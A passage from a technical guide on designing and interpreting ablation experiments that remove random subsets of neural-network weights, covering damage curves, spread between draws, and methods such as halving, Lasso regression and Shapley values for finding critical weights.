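| Many equal weights | 20 | 20 | 20 |
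| One critical weight, in R | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Two weights that back each other up, one in R | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Two weights that are both needed, one in R | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In the third case, removing either half has no effect, so an experimenter who tried only a few half-size removals might conclude that the set hardly matters. The 40-point gap between the loss and the recovery shows that each half can back up the other. In the fourth case, R looks critical when removed, but keeping only R doesn't help because the capability also needs a weight in the other half.

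Reverse trials need not require extra runs, because the experimenter can use the complements of the 10% draws as the 90% draws, and those of the 25% draws as the 75% draws. The results at paired fractions are then no longer independent, but the twenty draws at each fraction still are. At 50%, also running the complements would take another twenty trials.

A successful reverse trial does not mean that R can produce the capability by itself, because the rest of the network is still in place. In their search for circuits, Li and Janson instead disable everything outside a small subnetwork.

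### Controls at every fraction

For each control trial, the experimenter draws a subset of the selected set and replaces it with unselected weights matched by matrix and magnitude. Each fraction then has a control of the same size, and repeated trials show how much random sets vary. Shapira and colleagues used one control set for each of two models. Across twelve tests of sycophancy in each model, zeroing the control set changed the rate at which the model gave way by at most 0.5 percentage points. Those two sets had little effect in these tests, but one set per model cannot show how often other random sets would do harm. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* describes ten control runs with randomly ablated neurons. Five control runs per fraction are a reasonable minimum when the damage is consistently close to zero.

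The preserved capability should be measured after partial removals as well as after the full one, because a partial removal can do harm that the full one doesn't. Suppose a unit has two selected weights, 2 and −2, and both receive an input of 1. Their contributions cancel, so removing both leaves the unit's sum unchanged. Removing only the first lowers the sum by 2, which may disturb unrelated abilities. If a draw damages both the target and the preserved capability, the experimenter should not count it as evidence about the target alone.

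The preserved test needs about as many questions as the target test. Shapira and colleagues used 100 queries in one check of whether Qwen could still learn made-up labels from examples after they removed the sycophancy weights. Accuracy rose from 62% to 68%, but the standard error of each figure is nearly 5 points, so the rise may be due to chance.

### The cost of a full experiment

Five fractions with twenty draws each require 100 ablated versions of the model. Testing each version on 1,000 questions for the target capability and 1,000 for a preserved capability takes 200,000 evaluations. Five matched controls at each fraction and five for the full set add 30 versions and 60,000 evaluations. Scoring the intact model and the fully ablated one on both tests adds 4,000, for a total of 264,000.

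At 50 multiple-choice questions a second, this takes about an hour and a half. If each question needs a long written answer and the rate drops to one a second, it takes about three days. Changing the weights takes almost no time, since each trial overwrites at most 1,000 numbers.

When the budget is tight, the controls at intermediate fractions are the safest to cut, provided the full-size controls do no harm. Cutting the half-size draws from twenty to five would save only 15,000 target evaluations, but it would raise the risk of missing a critical weight from two in a million to 6%.

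### What a write-up should state

The saved list of weights removed in each draw is worth publishing along with the damage. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) represents each ablation as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per component, and uses a linear model to estimate the output from that string. With the lists, other researchers can fit such a model and check whether the effects of removing individual weights are additive, which the paper notes is far from obvious in advance.

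For readers to judge the result, a write-up should state:

- the number of selected weights, their distribution over layers and matrices, and how the experimenter chose them;
- the metric, the number of held-out questions, and the scores of the intact and fully ablated models;
- the removed fractions, with the exact number of weights at each;
- the number of draws per fraction, and whether they were independent or nested, uniform or balanced;
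- the replacement value, and the result of repeating some trials with another one;
- the damage from every draw, the weights it contained and the measurement error of a single score;
- the matching rule for the controls, the number of control draws and the damage from each;
- the preserved capabilities and their scores at every fraction;
- any reverse trials, paired with the removal of the same weights;
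- the probability that the design would have missed one individually critical weight, or a pair of weights that back each other up.

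## Reading the average loss and the spread between draws

The experiment yields one damage figure for each draw at each fraction of weights removed. The average damage, plotted against the fraction removed, forms the damage curve, and the curve's shape gives evidence on whether the weights' effects are additive. The standard deviation measures how far a typical draw falls from the average, and it helps to show whether many weights share the damage or a few account for most of it.

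### Why additive damage gives a straight line

Number the selected weights from 1 to k, and let d_i be the damage from zeroing weight i alone. Let X_i be 1 if a draw removes weight i and 0 if it does not. If damage is additive, the damage from a draw R is

D(R) = d_1·X_1 + d_2·X_2 + … + d_k·X_k

Every weight has the same probability p of falling in the draw, so the average of each X_i is p. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, which gives

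average damage = p·d_1 + p·d_2 + … + p·d_k = p·D

where D is the damage from removing the whole set.

In this result, the average loss depends only on the total damage, not on how that damage is divided among the weights. In the arithmetic example, the total is 40 points. If each of 1,000 weights contributes 0.04 points, removing any half of them causes a loss of 20 points. If one weight accounts for all 40 points, half of the draws include it and cause a loss of 40, the other half cause no loss, and the average is again 20. Both averages are 4 points when 10% of the weights are removed and 30 points when 75% are removed. More draws make the averages more precise but don't help distinguish the two cases, because both averages approach the same line.

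A straight damage curve is evidence that the effects of removing individual weights add up, but it doesn't show whether the capability depends on many weights or a few. Cheney and colleagues found a roughly linear fall in performance when they removed random weights from the first layer of AlexNet. That result is equally consistent with every weight in the layer mattering a little and with a small minority mattering a lot.

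### How interactions bend the line

An interaction is the part of a joint damage that smaller combinations do not account for. For two weights a and b it is

I(a, b) = D(a, b) − D(a) − D(b)

In the earlier example of a unit with two weights of 3, zeroing either weight raised the loss by 0.046 and zeroing both raised it by 0.691. The interaction is 0.691 − 0.046 − 0.046, or about 0.6. It is positive because each weight mostly compensates when the other is removed. If removing either of two weights causes the full damage D, the interaction is D − D − D = −D, because removing the second weight adds no further damage.

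For a group T of any size, the interaction is an alternating sum over all the subsets L of T:

I(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ T} (−1)^(|T| − |L|) · D(L)

where |T| is the number of weights in T. For three weights, this means taking the damage from all three, subtracting the damage from each pair and adding back the damage from each single weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, use the same alternating sum to measure interactions between parts of an image or a text.

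Adding up the interactions of every group that lies wholly inside R gives back the damage from R:

D(R) = Σ_{T ⊆ R} I(T)

A group contributes to this sum only if the draw removes all its members. When the experimenter removes each weight independently with probability p, a group of j weights disappears completely with probability p^j. The average damage is therefore a polynomial in p:

average damage = a_1·p + a_2·p² + … + a_k·p^k

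where a_j is the sum of all the interactions among j weights. With draws of fixed size the probabilities differ very slightly. A half-size draw from 1,000 weights contains a given pair with probability 0.2497 instead of 0.25.

The coefficient a_1 is the sum of the damages from removing each weight alone, and it sets the slope at the start of the curve. All the coefficients together add up to D, the damage at p = 1. If the curve starts more steeply than a straight line to D, the higher coefficients add up to a negative number, so the separate damages total more than the joint damage. If it starts less steeply, the joint damage is larger. For the unit with two weights of 3, the curve is about 0.09p + 0.6p². At p = 0.5 the average rise in the loss is 0.20, whereas a straight line would give 0.35.

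The curve does not determine the individual interactions. A set of 1,000 weights contains 499,500 pairs, and a_2 is only the total of their interactions. Even the totals are hard to separate, since measurements at five removed fractions can fix at most five coefficients of a polynomial that may have 1,000. It is usually enough to know whether the curve is straight or bends above or below the line.

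### Single points of failure and backups

Two simple arrangements produce strongly curved lines. In one, the set contains c weights, any one of which causes the full loss when it is missing. The capability survives only if the draw misses all c of them, so

average damage = D · (1 − (1 − p)^c)

With c = 10 and p = 0.1, the average is 65% of the full loss. In the other arrangement, r weights back one another up, and the capability fails only when all of them are gone:

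average damage = D · p^r

With r = 3 and p = 0.5, the average is 12.5% of the full loss.

| Removed fraction | Additive | Any one of 10 weights is enough to cause the loss | All of 3 weights must go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 25% | 94.4% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 12.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 100.0% | 42.2% |
| 90% | 90% | 100.0% | 72.9% |

If f is the average damage as a share of D, solving the formulas for c and r gives c = ln(1 − f) / ln(1 − p) and r = ln f / ln p. An average loss of 65% at p = 0.1 would point to ten single points of failure. Each count is meaningful only if the weights are arranged as its formula assumes, and the average loss cannot establish that.

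As with the straight line, any curve of average damage could come from many weights or from a few. A thousand equally important weights could be redundant enough that the damage grows with the cube of the share removed. At p = 0.5, their average damage would be 12.5% of D, the same as for three weights that back one another up. In the arithmetic example, however, every half-size draw from the thousand would do 5 points of damage, while with the three weights one draw in eight would do 40 points and the others none.

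A straight line does not prove additivity either, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the average. Suppose one pair of weights costs 20 points only if both are missing, and another pair costs 20 points as soon as either is missing. The average damage is

20p² + 20(2p − p²) = 40p

which is a perfectly straight line although neither pair is additive. The reverse trials expose this, because the loss from removing R and the loss from removing the rest of the set add up to 20, 40 or 60 points, depending on how the draw splits the pairs. If damage were additive, they would add up to 40 every time. A bend in the curve is therefore good evidence against additivity, while a straight line needs this further check. The choice of metric can also bend a curve, since accuracy need not fall in step with the underlying change in the model.

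### A plateau and a collapse in image networks

Results from real networks can be far from a straight line. Li and colleagues removed increasing shares of the parameters of two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, without retraining them. Both classifiers sort small colour pictures into ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The researchers tracked both accuracy and the interactions between image patches, and divided the process into three phases.

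| Phase | Share removed, ResNet-56 | Share removed, VGG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 14.6% | up to 59.8% | stays near 92.1% |
| 2 | up to 39.7% | up to 77.4% | falls to about 10.3% |
| 3 | up to 50.2% | up to 99.2% | stays near 10.0% |

Interactions were measured by choosing ten patches in each image and masking them in every possible combination. An interaction's order is the number of patches it involves. Orders one to three count as low and all others as high. An interaction counts as preserved if it is still present after pruning and still pushes the output in the same direction.

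In the first phase, pruning removed most of the high-order interactions, preserving about 30% of them by strength, against 82% of the low-order ones. Accuracy barely changed because the effects that disappeared almost cancelled one another. The researchers express this with an offsetting ratio:

κ = 1 − |sum of the removed effects| / sum of the absolute removed effects

The average ratio in this phase was 0.96, so removed effects with a combined size of 100 changed the output score by only 4. In the second phase the ratio fell to about 0.75, and by the end of that phase about 10% of the low-order interactions remained.

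Li and colleagues conclude that the loss of low-order interactions directly causes the fall in accuracy, but their measurements support a weaker claim. The interactions add up to the network's output score, so a network that has lost most of the interactions that do not cancel must, almost by definition, have a very different score. A correlation between the two does not explain why the low-order interactions persist for so long during pruning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical proof of this.

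The order of these interactions is the number of image patches involved, not the number of weights, so the percentages do not estimate a_1, a_2 and so on. The procedure could not be applied directly to weights, because ten patches have only 1,024 combinations but 1,000 weights have about 10^301. Interactions between weights can also cancel in the average while making individual draws differ.

A plateau under ordinary pruning does not predict one under random removal, because discarding the least important parts first produces a plateau even if damage is perfectly additive. Random draws remove important and unimportant weights at the same rate, so a plateau in their average loss indicates interactions. Li and colleagues note that all established methods of pruning transformers hurt performance unless further training follows, so language models may lack the long flat stretch seen in VGG-19.

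### The spread under additivity

The spread between draws shows what the average conceals. Its size follows from the same sum, D(R) = Σ d_i·X_i. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, of each X_i is p(1 − p). In a draw of fixed size, the X_i are not quite independent, because a weight that falls in the draw leaves one fewer place for the others. The covariance of any two of them, which measures how far they vary together, is

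cov(X_i, X_j) = −p(1 − p) / (k − 1)

The variance of a weighted sum combines the variances and covariances of its terms:

variance = p(1 − p) · [Σ d_i² − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{i ≠ j} d_i·d_j]

The last sum equals D² − Σ d_i², since squaring the total D produces every product d_i·d_j once, along with the squares. The only unknown left is Σ d_i², which depends on how unevenly the weights share the damage. The *effective number of weights* puts it on a more intuitive scale:

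K = (Σ d_i)² / Σ d_i² = D² / Σ d_i²

If ten weights each cause a tenth of the damage and the rest cause none, K is 10. If all k weights contribute equally, K is k. Substituting D²/K for Σ d_i² gives

variance = p(1 − p) · D² · (1/K − 1/k) · k/(k − 1)

When K = k, the variance is zero because every draw removes the same number of equally important weights. When K = 1, the outcome is D with probability p and zero otherwise, so the variance is p(1 − p)·D². The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so half-size draws produce the widest spread. At p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 60% as large as at p = 0.5.

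For the arithmetic example, with D = 40 points, k = 1,000 and p = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Weights that share the damage equally | K | Average damage | Standard deviation between draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Most sets will be less tidy. If 40 of the 1,000 weights cause 80% of the damage and the other 960 share the remaining 20%, K is 62 and the standard deviation is 2.5 points. K is closer to 40 than to 1,000 because squaring the damages gives the large ones more influence.

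If the experimenter removes each weight independently, the variance is p(1 − p)·D²/K, without the correction for k. Even a set of equally important weights then has a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

### What a test of 1,000 questions can resolve

Measured scores vary for a second reason. Two draws may do the same damage on an unlimited supply of questions and still differ on a test of 1,000, because they cause the model to fail on different questions. With an accuracy near 50%, this noise has a standard deviation of up to about 1.6 points. It is smaller if the ablated models tend to fail on the same questions. When the noise is independent of the draw's true damage, the two variances add:

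observed variance = variance between draws + noise variance

With 1.6 points of noise, the expected standard deviation is 1.6 points for 1,000 equal weights, 2.5 for 100, 6.5 for 10 and 20.1 for one. The last two cases are easy to recognize, but 1,000 weights are much harder to distinguish from 100. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the observed standard deviation over twenty draws will usually be between 1.1 and 2.1 points for the set with 1,000 equal weights and between 1.7 and 3.3 for the set with 100 important weights, so a result of 1.9 fits both.

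Adding questions helps more than adding draws here. With 5,000 questions, the noise falls to 0.7 points, and the usual ranges no longer overlap: 0.5 to 0.9 points for 1,000 equal weights and 1.4 to 2.7 for 100. Separating 1,000 weights from 300 would still be difficult, because the true standard deviation for 300 is only 1.0. The test is very good at detecting a handful of dominant weights but poor at counting the weights in a broadly shared capability. If no spread is visible, a report should give a lower limit on K, such as "at least 100", rather than claim proof that the weights have equal shares.

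The worst-case figure of 1.6 points may overstate the noise in a particular experiment. To avoid assuming a value, the experimenter can split the questions at random into two halves and compute the damage from each draw separately on each half. Noise in one half is unrelated to noise in the other, but a draw that contains an important weight does more damage on both. The covariance across draws between the damage on the two halves therefore estimates the variance between draws without the noise.

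Once the noise is known, the formula gives an estimate of K:

1/K = 1/k + ((k − 1)/k) · V / (p(1 − p)·D²)

where V is the observed variance minus the noise variance. Suppose twenty half-size draws have a standard deviation of 4 points and the noise is 1.5. Then V = 16 − 2.25 = 13.75, and K is about 28. The uncertainty is considerable. A 95% interval for the standard deviation translates into a range for K of roughly 12 to 54, so the experimenter can say that the capability depends on a few dozen weights but not that it depends on 28.

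### Sets with the same effective number

K summarizes how unequal the damages are in a single number, so quite different sets of damages can have the same K. K is 4 if one weight causes half the damage and the other 999 share the rest equally, and also if four weights cause a quarter of the damage each. In the arithmetic example, the standard deviation at p = 0.5 is 10 points in both cases.

The results of individual draws can distinguish two sets of weights that have the same K. With one dominant weight, draws that remove it cluster at about 30 points of damage, and the others cluster at about 10. With four equal weights, the damage can be 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 points, and the middle values are the most common. Only the first set has a single weight that accounts for half the loss, which matters far more to a description of the mechanism than the shared value of K. A histogram of the draws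 can reveal such clusters before anyone tries to identify the weights responsible.

In *From MNIST to ImageNet*, Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025) applied a less formal version of this reasoning to logic gate networks, which compute with operations such as AND and OR. Each class has its own group of output neurons that vote for it, and the class with the most votes wins. The vote totals are divided by a setting called the temperature, which affects how the network learns to use those neurons. The researchers removed output neurons at random from networks trained to read handwritten digits and plotted accuracy against the number removed per class.

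Networks with a low temperature produced rough curves, which became smoother as the temperature rose. Brändle and colleagues took the roughness as a sign that accuracy depended heavily on specific neurons, and the smoothness as a sign that information was spread more evenly. The mathematics supports the general idea, because along a single removal order, one removal that does a lot of damage produces a visible jump, while many that each do a little produce a gradual decline.

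However, roughness does not show what an important neuron contributes. At a temperature of 1, many output neurons were always on, always off or switching in step with others. Removing a neuron that is always on takes a constant vote away from its class, so some of the jumps may come from upsetting the balance between classes rather than from losing information about the digit. A replacement constant addresses the same problem for weights.

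### When the variance formula fails

The formula assumes that damage is additive and that removing a weight never improves the score. Weights whose removal does improve it, which have negative damage, can make a collective capability look concentrated. Suppose that removing any one of 550 weights lowers the score by 0.4 points and removing any one of the other 450 raises it by 0.4 points. The full damage is 220 − 180 = 40 points, and the formula gives K = 10. The standard deviation of half-size draws is 6.3 points, the same as if ten weights each caused 4 points of damage.

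Choosing weights by the signed score makes this less likely, although some measured effects may still have the opposite sign. Warning signs include draws that perform better than the intact model and partial removals that do more damage than full removal. If two weights had damages of 60 and −20 points, K would be 0.4, which is impossible when no damage is negative.

Interactions between weights also make the formula inaccurate. In the example of two pairs whose interactions cancel, the standard deviation at p = 0.5 is 12.2 points. The formula gives a K of about 2.7, even though the damage depends on four weights in two different arrangements. The experimenter should therefore calculate K only after the curve and the reverse trials show no sign of substantial interactions.

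The spread is still useful when the formula does not apply. If every draw's damage lies between 0 and D and the average is a share f of D, the standard deviation cannot exceed

D · √(f(1 − f))

The standard deviation reaches this limit only if every draw causes either no damage or all of it. Dividing the observed standard deviation, with the noise removed, by the limit gives a number from 0 to 1. A value near 0 means that the outcome depends almost entirely on how many weights a draw contains, while a value near 1 means that it depends on whether the draw includes particular weights.

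If removing any one of ten weights causes the whole 40-point loss, the standard deviation of the loss is 19.1 points at p = 0.1. For three weights that back one another up, it is 13.2 points at p = 0.5. Both figures equal the limit, so the ratio of standard deviation to limit is 1 in each case. A ratio of 1 therefore indicates all-or-nothing outcomes, but not how many weights are responsible. When the curve is steep or shallow, the spread is best measured at the removed fraction where the average damage is about half of D, which is about 7% for the ten weights and 79% for the three. Removing half the weights in each draw would be a poor choice for the ten, because nearly all draws would cause the full loss and the spread would almost disappear.

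### An earlier argument about brains

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before researchers could damage a network, restore it and try again. In 1929 Karl Lashley reported that rats with larger injuries to the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, made more errors while learning a maze. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley report that the correlation between the extent of the injury and the number of errors was 0.86 for a maze with eight blind alleys, 0.65 for a maze with three and 0.30 for a maze with one.

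Lashley called this relation mass action, which W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes as a loss of efficiency in proportion to the extent of the injury. He also proposed equipotentiality, the idea that any intact part of a functional area can take over the work of a missing part. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* recounts a related experiment in which 19 rats learned the way out of a maze before Lashley injured between 14% and 50% of their cortex. He concluded that brain functions must be distributed across the whole brain.

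An increase in average errors with the size of a brain injury does not alone show that an ability is spread across the cortex. Finding the way through a maze may require sight, touch and a sense of movement, each with its own area of cortex. A larger injury is likely to damage more of these areas, so errors would increase even if every function had a fixed location.

Lashley and Wiley collected more data, from 127 injured rats and 60 intact ones. In one maze, on which they trained 125 of the injured rats and all the intact ones, the intact rats made an average of 33 errors after the first trial. The average was 53 for rats that had lost less than 10% of the cortex, 143 for losses of 10% to 19%, 293 for 20% to 29% and 449 for 30% to 39%. The best-fitting curve was

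E = 38.39 · e^(0.0698·L)

where E is the number of errors and L the percentage of cortex lost. Errors doubled with roughly every ten percentage points, so the relation was far from a straight line. The researchers attached no importance to the exact form of the curve.

Lashley and Wiley also compared rats whose injuries lay mainly in one area and covered about 16% of the cortex on average. This comparison addresses location more directly than the overall correlation does. Rats with injuries to the areas for movement, touch and vision averaged 154, 173 and 157 errors, while those with injuries to the auditory area averaged 92. But the groups had only 11 to 14 rats each, and they considered their data inconclusive on whether all areas were equivalent.

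Rats with similar amounts of damage performed very differently. One that had lost 24.9% of its cortex made 1,855 errors in the longest maze and 479 in the next one, while another that had lost 25.3% made 131 and 17. In a neural network, a gap that large would suggest that one removal had hit an important part that the other missed. Lashley and Wiley considered whether different rats relied on different areas but found no direct evidence for it. For almost every rat that did surprisingly well, they could find another with a practically identical injury that did poorly. Some of the spread must therefore have come from differences between the animals or from chance, rather than from the location of the injury.

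This difficulty does not arise with a neural network, because every draw starts from the same model. With greedy decoding, the spread between draws can come only from which weights each draw removed and from noise due to the choice of questions.

### From the observed pattern to a conclusion

The following table applies when the full damage is large, all draws are the same size, and the experimenter has allowed for test noise. "All or nothing" means that nearly every draw causes either almost no damage or almost the full amount.

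| Shape of the average | Spread between draws | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | No larger than the noise | Collective: many weights share the loss, and their effects roughly add up. The noise sets a lower limit on K. |
| Straight | Moderate, in a single cluster | Between collective and concentrated. If the reverse trials support additivity and there are no signs of negative damages, K estimates how many weights matter. |
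| Straight | Large, in separate clusters | Concentrated, if the reverse trials support additivity: one or a few weights cause much of the loss. |
| Straight, but the losses in paired reverse trials do not add up to D | Any | Interactions cancel in the average, and K is not valid. |
| Steep at first, then flat | Small | Collective and fragile: the loss of a small share of many weights is enough to cause most of the damage. |
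| Steep at first, then flat | All or nothing at small fractions | Concentrated in several weights, any one of which can cause the full loss. |
| Flat at first, then steep | Small | Collective with slack: many weights contribute, and the capability tolerates the loss of some of them. |
| Flat at first, then steep | All or nothing at large fractions | Concentrated in a few weights that back one another up. |

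## Finding which weights are critical

When draws of the same size cause widely different amounts of damage, a few weights probably cause much of it. The experimenter can then try to identify those weights, using the same model, selected set and questions.

### Removing each weight alone

The most direct method is to zero one weight, measure the damage, restore the weight and move on to the next. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 questions, this takes a million evaluations, or about five and a half hours at 50 questions a second. At the same rate, testing 40,000 weights would take about nine days, and testing every weight in an eight-billion-weight model would take about 5,000 years.

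A test of 1,000 questions can easily detect a weight whose removal lowers accuracy by 13 points, but a drop of 0.04 points amounts to less than one answer. Average loss is more sensitive than accuracy because it also reflects changes in probability that don't change the answer. Even so, measuring small effects takes a great deal of data. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 study by Anthropic researchers in Transformer Circuits Thread, gives an idea of how much.

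The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million *virtual weights*. A virtual weight is a product of the model's matrices that gives the direct effect of one unit on another, for example of the current token on a candidate for the next one. Its *helpfulness* is how much ablating it raises the loss on average. A single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so they averaged each weight's effect across a billion tokens, which was feasible for only a random sample of 7,765 weights.

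About 48% of the sample had positive helpfulness, and about 13% had no effect at all. The positive effects were very uneven. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights would be enough to preserve 90% of the total. That is a small share, but it still amounts to about eight million of the 331 million weights.

The size of a virtual weight did not reliably indicate whether it helped the prediction. When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. These results do not apply directly to stored weights, because removing one virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the stored weights.

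Removing weights one at a time misses those that can compensate for each other, like the two weights of 3 in the earlier example. A simple check is to add up the damage from each single removal and compare the total with the full damage. A total far below the full damage suggests that weights compensate for one another, and a total far above it suggests that their effects overlap.

Whether the separate effects of removing two parts add up to more or less than their joint effect can depend on the metric. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple parts called subcomponents. After the text "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The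 separate falls in probability add up to 0.693, more than the joint fall of 0.501, but the separate rises in loss add up to 2.05, less than the joint rise of 2.48. The two subcomponents therefore seem to overlap when measured by probability and to back each other up when measured by loss, so the experimenter should choose the metric before interpreting the sum.

### Removing weights in order of their score

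Ordered removal tests the importance scores with far fewer runs. The experimenter zeroes the highest-scored 10% of the set, then the highest-scored 25%, and so on. The experimenter then repeats this starting from the lowest scores. Testing five fractions in each direction requires ten ablated versions of the model. The gap between the two resulting curves and the curve for random removal measures how well the score ranks the weights.

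Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 arithmetic weights cause 32 of the 40 points of damage and the other 960 share the remaining 8. With a perfect ranking, removing the top 100 weights causes 32.5 points of damage and removing the bottom 100 causes 0.8. Removing a random 100 causes 4 on average. All three figures are about 4 if the score used to rank the weights is uninformative, or if every weight matters equally. How much the damage varies between random draws shows which explanation applies.

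The two curves also allow the same check for interaction as the reverse trials. If damage is additive, the loss from removing the top 10% and the loss from removing the bottom 90% add up to the full 40 points.

Ordered removal can mislead when it ranks weights from different layers together. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked the neurons of small image networks by several measures, including mutual information, which is how much a neuron's output reveals about the image's class. They averaged results over at least 35 networks per setting. When they ranked all neurons together in the networks that classified digits, removing those with the lowest mutual information did more harm than removing neurons at random, which made the informative neurons look less important.

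Within single layers, the relation was usually reversed. First-layer neurons had low scores because they detect general features, but the second layer depended on those features. Many second-layer neurons had high scores and were redundant. Amjad and colleagues call this an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. The pattern within layers was clear for one common type of neuron but weaker for another.

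Shapira and colleagues converted scores to percentile ranks within each matrix. This puts the scores on a common scale, but a weight in the top 1% of one matrix may still matter much less than a weight in the top 1% of another. If the selected set covers many layers, the experimenter should therefore also run ordered removal within each layer.

A score may also be more accurate at one end of the ranking than at the other. The Anthropic researchers ranked virtual weights by an estimate of how much each one changes the model's predictions. Removing the lowest-ranked 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Ranking by magnitude did far worse. In the middle of the ranking, however, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. A long flat stretch at the start of a lowest-first curve shows that the lowest-ranked weights hardly matter, but not that the score ranks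 the rest correctly.

### Halving the set

Repeated halving finds a single critical weight without using scores. Suppose one weight among 1,000 causes the whole 40-point loss. The experimenter splits the set at random into two halves of 500 and zeroes each half in turn. Only the half containing the critical weight produces the loss when zeroed. The experimenter then splits that half into sets of 250, and continues until one weight remains. This takes at most ten rounds and 20 ablated versions, which can be tested in less than seven minutes at 50 questions a second. Searching a set of k weights takes about log₂ k rounds.

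Testing only one half per round would save runs, but testing both shows whether the method still applies:

| Damage from the two halves | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all from one half | The critical weights are in that half | Split it again |
| Some from each half | Important weights in both halves, or a collective capability | Follow the half with more damage; stop if the damage keeps shrinking with the number of weights |
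| Nearly all from each half | Each half contains something the capability cannot do without | Follow both halves |
| Almost none from either half | Weights in one half back up weights in the other | Search with one half already removed |

If removing each of three weights lowers the score by about 13 points, removing one half of the set might lower it by 27 points and removing the other half by 13. Repeatedly splitting the half with the larger loss leads to one of the three weights. The experimenter then takes that weight out of the set, leaves it intact in the model and starts again with the other 999.

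Ordinary halving always fails when two weights back each other up. The search narrows the set down to one weight, so it must eventually put the two in different halves, and then removing either half alone does no damage. The first round separates them about half the time.

If halves A and B each contain one weight of the pair, the experimenter keeps all of A zeroed and repeatedly halves B, looking for the part whose removal now causes the loss. Nine rounds isolate the weight in B. The experimenter then restores A, keeps only that weight zeroed and searches A in the same way. The whole search takes 19 rounds, far fewer than the 499,500 trials needed to test every pair.

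The splits can also follow the model's structure, much as Orgad and colleagues searched over ranges of layers. This shows within a few rounds where the damage comes from, but important weights in different layers will end up in different halves early on.

### Estimating shares from the random draws

If the experimenter saved the list of weights removed in each random draw, they can identify critical weights without any new runs. For each weight, they compare the average damage in draws that removed it with the average damage in draws that kept it.

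If one weight out of 1,000 causes the whole loss, twenty draws that each remove a random half of the weights are usually enough to identify it. That weight is in every draw that did damage and in none of the others. Any other weight has about a one-in-a-million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of matching this pattern, so the chance that any of the other 999 matches is about 0.1%. With only ten draws, about one other weight would match by chance.

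Several important weights are harder to separate, and here regression helps. It treats the damage in draw i as a sum of the shares of the removed weights:

damage_i = Σ_j X_ij · d_j + error_i

X_ij is 1 if draw i removed weight j and 0 otherwise, and d_j is the share to be estimated. A hundred draws cannot determine 1,000 separate shares. The experimenter can estimate one share per layer instead, or assume that most shares are close to zero. A method called the Lasso builds in the second assumption by choosing the shares that minimize

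Σ_i (damage_i − Σ_j X_ij · d_j)² + λ · Σ_j |d_j|

The last term penalizes every nonzero share, and λ sets how strongly. The theory of compressed sensing, the recovery of a few large values from a small number of combined measurements, suggests that finding s important weights among k takes a number of draws proportional to s · log(k/s). For three weights among 1,000, this is about 17 times a constant that depends on the noise and the design.

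In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed random groups of attention heads in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, measured accuracy on about 100 problems, and used the Lasso to estimate how much each head contributed to accuracy. Zeroing as few as five of the heads with the largest estimated contributions lowered performance on the target task by up to 60%, while largely preserving unrelated abilities. The method needed up to 50 times fewer evaluations than removing heads one by one. The estimates were more stable when each head was removed about equally often than when the groups were drawn purely at random. The method treats interactions between heads as noise, so it can miss heads that matter only in combination.

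Earlier work on image classifiers shows how many draws a regression may need when it does not assume that only a few parts matter. COAR, the method introduced in 2024 by *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fits a separate linear model for each image:

| Model | Components | Share removed per draw | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
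| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer | 82,944 matrix rows | 5% | 200,000 |

The researchers then used the estimated shares to predict the effect of new random removals. In ResNet-50, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the outcomes, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of single removals. So a part's effect when removed alone poorly predicted its effect when hundreds of others were missing too. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, because of interactions between parts or errors in the estimated shares. But the estimates were good enough to find eight filters whose removal cut accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy.

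The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, divides the damage among the weights even when they interact. The experimenter removes the weights one at a time in a random order and records how much damage each removal adds. The Shapley value of weight i is the average of this figure over all possible orders:

φ_i = average of [D(weights before i, and i) − D(weights before i)]

The Shapley values of all the components add up to the damage caused by removing all of them. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated these values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. They could not test every order of removal, so they sampled random ones. They also stopped following an order once the network had effectively failed, and concentrated further sampling on filters whose place among the most important was still uncertain. Each of these last two measures made the estimation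 roughly ten times faster. Removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not affect accuracy.

The fairness of the Shapley value has a price, which a pair of weights with a joint damage of 40 points makes visible. The table gives the figure that each method assigns to either weight:

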